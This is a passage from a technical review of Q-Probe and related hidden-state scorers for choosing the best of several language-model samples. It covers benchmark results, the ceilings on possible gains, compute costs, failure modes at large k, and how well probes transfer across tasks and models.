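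| Method | Answers drawn per prompt | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 1 | 37.86 |
| Offline PPO | 1 | 44.07 |
| DPO | 1 | 44.97 |
| KTO | 1 | 51.46 |
| Q-Probe | 48 | 50.10 |
| KTO plus Q-Probe | 48 | 55.01 |
| Ceiling (best of 48 according to GPT-4) | 48 | 91.59 |

Q-Probe beat offline PPO and DPO by 5 to 6 points with a fifth of their training data, and roughly matched KTO. But Q-Probe chose from 48 answers, while the other methods used one answer each, and Li and colleagues took those methods' scores from an earlier report on KTO instead of rerunning them. They also didn't test a full-size reward model on the same 48 answers, so the 12-point gain over the starting model could come largely from having 48 tries and any reasonable scorer. The result shows that a linear probe is good enough to benefit from the extra samples, but not that it uses them better than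 a reward model would.

Offline PPO and DPO were also weak baselines at this model size. In *KTO*, the later version of the report that supplied the scores, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that such methods gave "virtually no gains" over supervised fine-tuning for models of up to 7 billion parameters. This finding is hard to reconcile with the 7-point gain for DPO in the table, and it makes beating DPO by 5 points less impressive.

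The smaller differences may be noise. In a similar evaluation of another model, Ethayarajh and colleagues give 90% confidence intervals of 3 to 4 points either side of each win rate. By that standard, KTO and Q-Probe are indistinguishable, and the 3.6 points that Q-Probe adds to KTO are at best weak evidence of an improvement. The judge, GPT-4, is also imperfect, and agreed with individual people only about two thirds of the time in their checks.

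Most of the improvement came from the first few samples. The win rate rose more slowly after around k = 5, so a user could get much of the benefit with about a tenth as much sampling.

Li and colleagues used 20% of the training data, and adding more helped little. They also tried probes with two and three layers, which did worse than the linear probe, and they attribute this to overfitting. Every probe made 150 passes through its data, so more data also meant more training steps. A shorter run might have helped the deeper probes, but the linear probe worked without that tuning.

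### How much of the possible gain did Q-Probe capture?

Raw gains are hard to compare across tasks, because a probe can only add what the batch of 48 makes available. A fairer measure is the share of the gap between the base model and the ceiling:

(Q-Probe − base) / (ceiling − base).

The ceiling depends on k, so the shares are comparable only because all the experiments used 48 samples. For preferences, the ceiling is probably too high, because GPT-4 judged all 48 answers and one mistaken verdict in an answer's favour was enough to count the prompt as winnable. If all 48 answers were worse than the reference, and GPT-4 had an independent 5% chance of wrongly preferring each one, 91% of prompts would still count as winnable. Fowler and colleagues found that a related bias, from choosing the best model for each question using noisy scores, inflated estimated accuracy by up to 8.7%. The true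 share for preferences may therefore be higher than 23%.

The last column measures the gap from greedy decoding rather than from a random sample. All Q-Probe scores for code come from probes trained with the policy-gradient loss, with no solved examples in the prompt.

| Task | Random sample | Q-Probe | Ceiling | Share of gap closed | Share measured from greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
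| MBPP, Code-LLaMA-7B | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 36% | 21% |
| HumanEval, Code-LLaMA-7B | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.77 | 19% | 9% |
| GSM8K | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 36% | 31% |
| MBPP, GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 27% | 27% |
| Preferences, LLaMA-7B | 37.86% | 50.10% | 91.59% | 23% | no greedy score |

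## When the method is worth using, and how it fails

A selector can't return an answer that the base model never produced. Before training a probe, a user should therefore sample perhaps 48 completions for each of a hundred or so labelled prompts and calculate pass@48, the share of prompts with at least one correct completion. The gap between pass@48 and the greedy score is the most that any selector could add. In Li and colleagues' experiments on code and mathematics, Q-Probe closed between 9% and 31% of this gap. If the gap is 10 points, a gain of one to three points is a reasonable forecast.

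The same samples also give the ceiling for a smaller k. If c of n completions are correct, a random group of k contains at least one correct completion with probability

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For a prompt with 3 successes in 48, only 43% of groups of 8 contain a correct answer. Averaging this probability over prompts gives pass@k.

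If the tests are also available when a user sends a request, the probe is unnecessary, because running the tests on all 48 programs will find one that passes if any does.

### Fine-tune once, or sample every time?

Fitting a probe takes seconds, while fine-tuning with LoRA takes hours, but Q-Probe generates k completions per query and a fine-tuned model generates one. Suppose fine-tuning takes four hours on a GPU that can generate 10 completions a second in batches. The GPU could generate 144,000 completions in that time. Q-Probe needs k − 1 extra completions per query, so the two methods have used the same total GPU time after 144,000/(k − 1) queries.

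| k | Extra completions per query | Queries to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 36,000 |
| 8 | 7 | about 20,600 |
| 48 | 47 | about 3,100 |

Q-Probe uses less compute than fine-tuning only below these numbers. The GPU figures are only illustrative, and the calculation assumes that both methods give equally good answers. It also leaves out the labelled training completions, which both methods need. At the same speed, generating 200 completions for each of the 464 MBPP prompts would take about 2.6 hours.

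Generating the k completions in parallel shortens the wait but still uses capacity that could serve other requests. Q-Probe is therefore best suited to a task with few queries, or to many small tasks that each have too little traffic to justify a fine-tuning run.

A probe can be useful even where sampling 48 answers per query would take too much compute. Li and colleagues suggest that a user with more traffic could train the model on the selected answers, so that each query would again need only one generation. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Getting the Parameters Right*, tried something similar on tool calls, which are structured requests from a model to other software. They fine-tuned a model on a small labelled set and had it sample several calls for each unlabelled instruction. A linear probe scored the calls, and they kept the best one if its score passed a threshold. Fine-tuning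 on the enlarged set raised the share of fully correct calls from 51.6% to 59.6%, averaged over five models and seven datasets. Keeping every self-generated call gave 53.9%.

### When the probe is nearly free

Li and colleagues state that a separate reward model doubles the computation best-of-N needs at inference, while a Q-probe adds almost none. This is about right in arithmetic operations if the reward model is the same size as the base model. A 7-billion-parameter model performs roughly 14 billion operations to write or read a token. The probe multiplies and adds 4,096 numbers once per completion, which takes about 8,000 operations. A reward model less than doubles the elapsed time, because it can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once, while the base model has to generate them one at a time.

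The probe takes less compute than a reward model of the same size only if the hidden states are saved during generation. If the serving software discards them, the model has to process each finished completion again, which takes as much compute as running the reward model. Yu and colleagues' version of probe selection adds one such pass per candidate. Taking the embeddings from a second model, as in the GPT-3.5 experiment, also removes the advantage, because the second model has to process each completion.

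Li and Zhu estimate that, when the hidden states are saved, their small hidden-state scorer, HSRM, needs about five orders of magnitude fewer operations per candidate than a 7-billion-parameter reward model. HSRM's weights take up 4 to 7 megabytes, compared with about 15 gigabytes for the reward model.

### Are the embeddings available?

Anyone running an open-weight model can read its hidden states directly. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that text-only APIs don't provide them. Embeddings sold as a separate product are a poor substitute, as the GPT-3.5 results showed, so before using the method with a hosted model, it is worth checking that the API returns hidden states from the model that writes the answers.

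Where an API returns token probabilities, they may partly substitute for hidden states. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a selector called SWIFT on logits, the raw scores that a model converts into next-token probabilities, in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*. It averaged 52.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 57.5% when trained on hidden states and 45.7% for a single random sample. But they ran this test on open models, and an API may return values for only the few most likely tokens.

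### Is one linear score enough?

Q-Probe uses one vector from one layer for the whole completion. SWIFT uses every token and every layer. For token t, it joins the hidden states from all layers into one long vector and computes two weighted sums. One is a reward rₜ. The other goes through the function σ to give a gate gₜ between 0 and 1, which sets how much the token counts. The score of the answer is

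R = Σₜ gₜrₜ / Σₜ gₜ.

On Llama-3.1-8B, SWIFT has about 270,000 weights. Guo and colleagues trained it on eight answers to each of 6,000 problems and tested it with three generating models at N = 4, 16 and 64. It averaged 57.5% on MATH, compared with 52.9% for the best text reward model they tried, which had about 7.5 billion parameters.

Part of this lead may come from training on the right task. SWIFT was trained on the same models' answers to the same kind of problem, while most of the reward models were used without further training. Guo and colleagues therefore fine-tuned one 7-billion-parameter reward model on SWIFT's training problems. It scored 88.4% on GSM8K, close to SWIFT's 89.0%, but fell further behind on MATH, at 51.1%. This suggests that the hidden states help on harder problems, although the fine-tuning used a small LoRA adapter and better tuning might have raised the reward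 model's scores.

Processing every token increases the storage needed for training. Storing all the hidden states for SWIFT's 48,000 training answers on Llama-3.1-8B would take about 13 terabytes at two bytes per number, if every answer had the maximum length of 1,024 tokens. Using only four layers would cut this to about 1.6 terabytes. That change lowered average accuracy on three mathematics datasets only from 74.6% to 74.5%.

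HSRM, a less simple method, takes the final-layer state at the end of each reasoning step and passes the sequence through a small transformer with about 2 million parameters. Li and Zhu tested it on four mathematics datasets with four sizes of Qwen3, and it matched or beat a 55-million-parameter text verifier in 15 of the 16 settings. It did worse than a 7-billion-parameter process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, on the harder datasets, especially AIME competition problems. A large specialised reward model is still worth considering for users who need the best accuracy on hard mathematics.

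One of Li and Zhu's comparisons supports using a single embedding. On GSM8K, HSRM chose correctly 86.1% of the time using only the last hidden state of each answer and 86.3% using the states from every step, so the final state apparently contained most of the useful information. However, both versions used the small transformer, so the comparison doesn't show that a linear function would do as well.

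Where the embedding is taken from matters more for models that write a long private deliberation before answering. Li and Zhu tested HSRM on Qwen3-4B in its thinking mode, and the within-problem AUC rose from 0.67 to 0.88 when they used only states from after the deliberation instead of states from the whole output. The deliberation may contain wrong ideas that the model later drops, so states from it can reflect errors that are not in the answer.

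Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Multi-Step Reasoning by Probing Internal States*, trained a small transformer, with under 10 million parameters, to score a language model's reasoning steps while the model is still writing. It matched or beat process reward models up to 810 times its size on mathematics, planning and general-knowledge questions. Scoring steps lets a system drop a bad line of reasoning early, which Q-Probe can't do because it needs the finished answer.

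The published comparisons for SWIFT and HSRM don't include Q-Probe, and Ni and colleagues mainly compare their method with process reward models, so it is unclear how much the extra tokens, layers and parameters improve on a well-trained linear probe. Since the linear probe takes seconds to fit, it makes sense to try it first and move to one of these designs only if it falls far short of the ceiling.

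### After training: does the probe beat simple selectors?

A probe can improve accuracy without detecting anything subtle about correctness. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) trained a linear probe on a 2.6-billion-parameter model that passes each token through the same layers several times. The model gave four sampled answers to each logic puzzle, and the probe chose one. On 39 held-out puzzles with both right and wrong answers among the samples, it chose a right answer 34 times, compared with 23 expected by chance.

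That result is weaker than it looks. Kirin also tested a selector that used only length and format, such as whether the answer had a final-answer line or had hit the length limit, and it chose correctly 35 times. In 34 of the 39 groups, at least one answer was so malformed that the grading program could not extract a choice. In 26 of those groups, every properly formed answer was correct, so avoiding the malformed ones was enough.

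Kirin then resampled until all four answers were well formed. On 32 questions, the probe chose correctly 27 times and the length-and-format selector 24 times, while random choice would be right about 21 times. The probe may have been using something beyond format, but a difference of three questions is too small to tell. It makes sense to discard malformed answers before any comparison, because a simple rule can remove them.

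Majority voting is the other control to run. Xi and colleagues sampled answers to factual questions from Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B and chose the one that a linear probe scored highest. This did about as well as taking the most common answer, and both methods were far below the ceiling. Among answers to the same question, the probe's AUC was only 0.65 for Qwen and 0.64 for Ministral. The probe was much better at separating questions the model usually gets right from those it usually gets wrong.

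Two features of that experiment may have made the probe worse at selecting answers. The probe used the hidden state just before the final answer, while a Q-probe's embedding covers the whole completion. The experiment's probe was also fitted to correctness across all questions, which rewards predicting how difficult a question is. Q-Probe's policy-gradient and pairwise losses avoid that problem, so Xi and colleagues' result is stronger evidence against probes fitted to labels pooled across questions than against Q-Probe.

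Li and Zhu also tested even simpler selectors, including the answer's total log-probability, its average uncertainty per token, and its length. HSRM beat the best of these in 12 of 16 settings, by at most 2.4 points, tied in 2 and lost in 2. The comparison favours the simple selectors, because Li and Zhu picked the best one for each setting after seeing the results. Even so, a user can compute all of them from the samples already drawn, and a probe that doesn't beat them isn't worth maintaining.

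Majority voting needs answers that can be grouped, such as numbers or short facts. Programs can be grouped by their outputs on the same inputs, if running them is safe. Open-ended answers often can't be grouped, which makes the length control more important.

These experiments independently test the idea behind Q-Probe, but they use other models, tasks and training losses. They don't replicate the scores that Li and colleagues reported.

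### Does a larger k make the answers worse?

Drawing more completions makes it more likely that the batch contains a good answer, but also that it contains a bad one the selector overrates. Suppose 30% of completions are correct and score 1, 69% are wrong and score 0, and 1% are wrong but score 2. Choosing the highest-scoring of k completions returns a correct answer if at least one is correct and none are overrated, which has probability 0.99ᵏ − 0.69ᵏ.

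| k | Chance of returning a correct answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 5 | 79% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 48 | 62% |
| 200 | 13% |

The best k here is 10. This probe would look excellent on a small batch, and its overall AUC would be about 0.99, because overrated answers are so rare. A high AUC therefore doesn't make a large k safe, since a large k works only if the very highest scores belong to good answers. A user can check this by reading the top-scoring failures on held-out prompts.

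A real scorer can do worse than random choice, and its accuracy can fall as it chooses among more answers. Guo and colleagues used a text reward model, EurusRM-7B, to choose among Ministral-8B's answers to multiple-choice algebra problems. A random answer was right 56.6% of the time. The reward model's choice was right 48.4% of the time with 4 answers, 34.6% with 16 and 27.2% with 64. After they fine-tuned it on the same kind of problem, its choice was right 71% to 72% of the time, whether it had 4, 16 or 64 answers. This suggests that the original scorer was poorly matched to the task, a problem that training on the base model's own completions should reduce.

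A large k may also bring little benefit when the scorer is good. Across eight settings on GSM8K and MATH-500, going from 8 answers to 64 raised HSRM's accuracy by at most 1.2 points. Starting with k = 8 and increasing it only while held-out accuracy rises would save most of the sampling compute and reveal any decline like the one Li and colleagues saw with two of their losses. If accuracy falls early, raising β is another option.

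### Will the probe work on another task or model?

Li and colleagues ask whether the probes for different tasks might be similar, in which case one probe could serve many tasks. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) give some evidence against this similarity. For each of three tasks, they averaged the difference between the hidden states of correct and incorrect answers over 50 examples. The tasks were school science questions, biology questions, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

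They compared the resulting directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In small Llama and Qwen models, every pair of tasks had a similarity between −0.16 and 0.16. In Gemma-2-2B, the science direction had a similarity of 0.30 with the TruthfulQA direction and 0.25 with the biology one. Results also varied among the larger models. The directions were even closer to perpendicular in Llama-3.1-8B, but the science and biology directions had a similarity of 0.31 in Qwen-2.5-7B.

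Low similarity does not mean that a probe is useless elsewhere. Noise in directions estimated from 50 examples also lowers the cosine. And in the small Qwen model, the science direction improved biology accuracy by 20 points over choosing the answer with the highest log-probability, even though the two directions were nearly perpendicular. Direct tests of transfer are therefore more informative:

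| Science direction applied to | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World history | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
| TruthfulQA | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| Sentence completion (HellaSwag) | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |

The numbers are percentage-point changes relative to log-probability. A direction fitted to TruthfulQA itself gained 38 to 45 points there, so the science direction missed most of the possible gain even where it helped. On sentence completion, it did much worse than log-probability.

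Changing the answer format can also remove the benefit. Armstrong and colleagues had a model write five free-form answers to each trivia question and used the science direction to choose among them. Accuracy was 35.3%, slightly below the 36.0% from greedy decoding, although a perfect selector would have reached 46.7%. They think this happened because the direction was fitted to short, fixed answers, but they didn't test one fitted to free-form answers.

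Transfer between closely related tasks is more promising. Li and Zhu trained HSRM on GSM8K or MATH-500 and applied it to Olympiad problems without retraining, where it beat the 55-million-parameter text verifier at every model size. But Yu and colleagues report that their tool-call probe loses accuracy outside the dataset, model and sampling temperature used to train it, and they fit a new probe for each domain. Within its own domain, selecting with the probe added 4.2 points for models without fine-tuning and 4.6 for fine-tuned ones.

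A small update to the base model may not require a new probe. Yu and colleagues' probe had an AUC of 0.99 on the original checkpoint and 0.98 on the next one. A model from another family needs new training completions and a new probe, because it represents text differently and its embeddings may have a different length. After any change of model, prompt format or sampling settings, a user should compare the probe again with a random pick, majority voting and the length-and-format selector on fresh labelled prompts.
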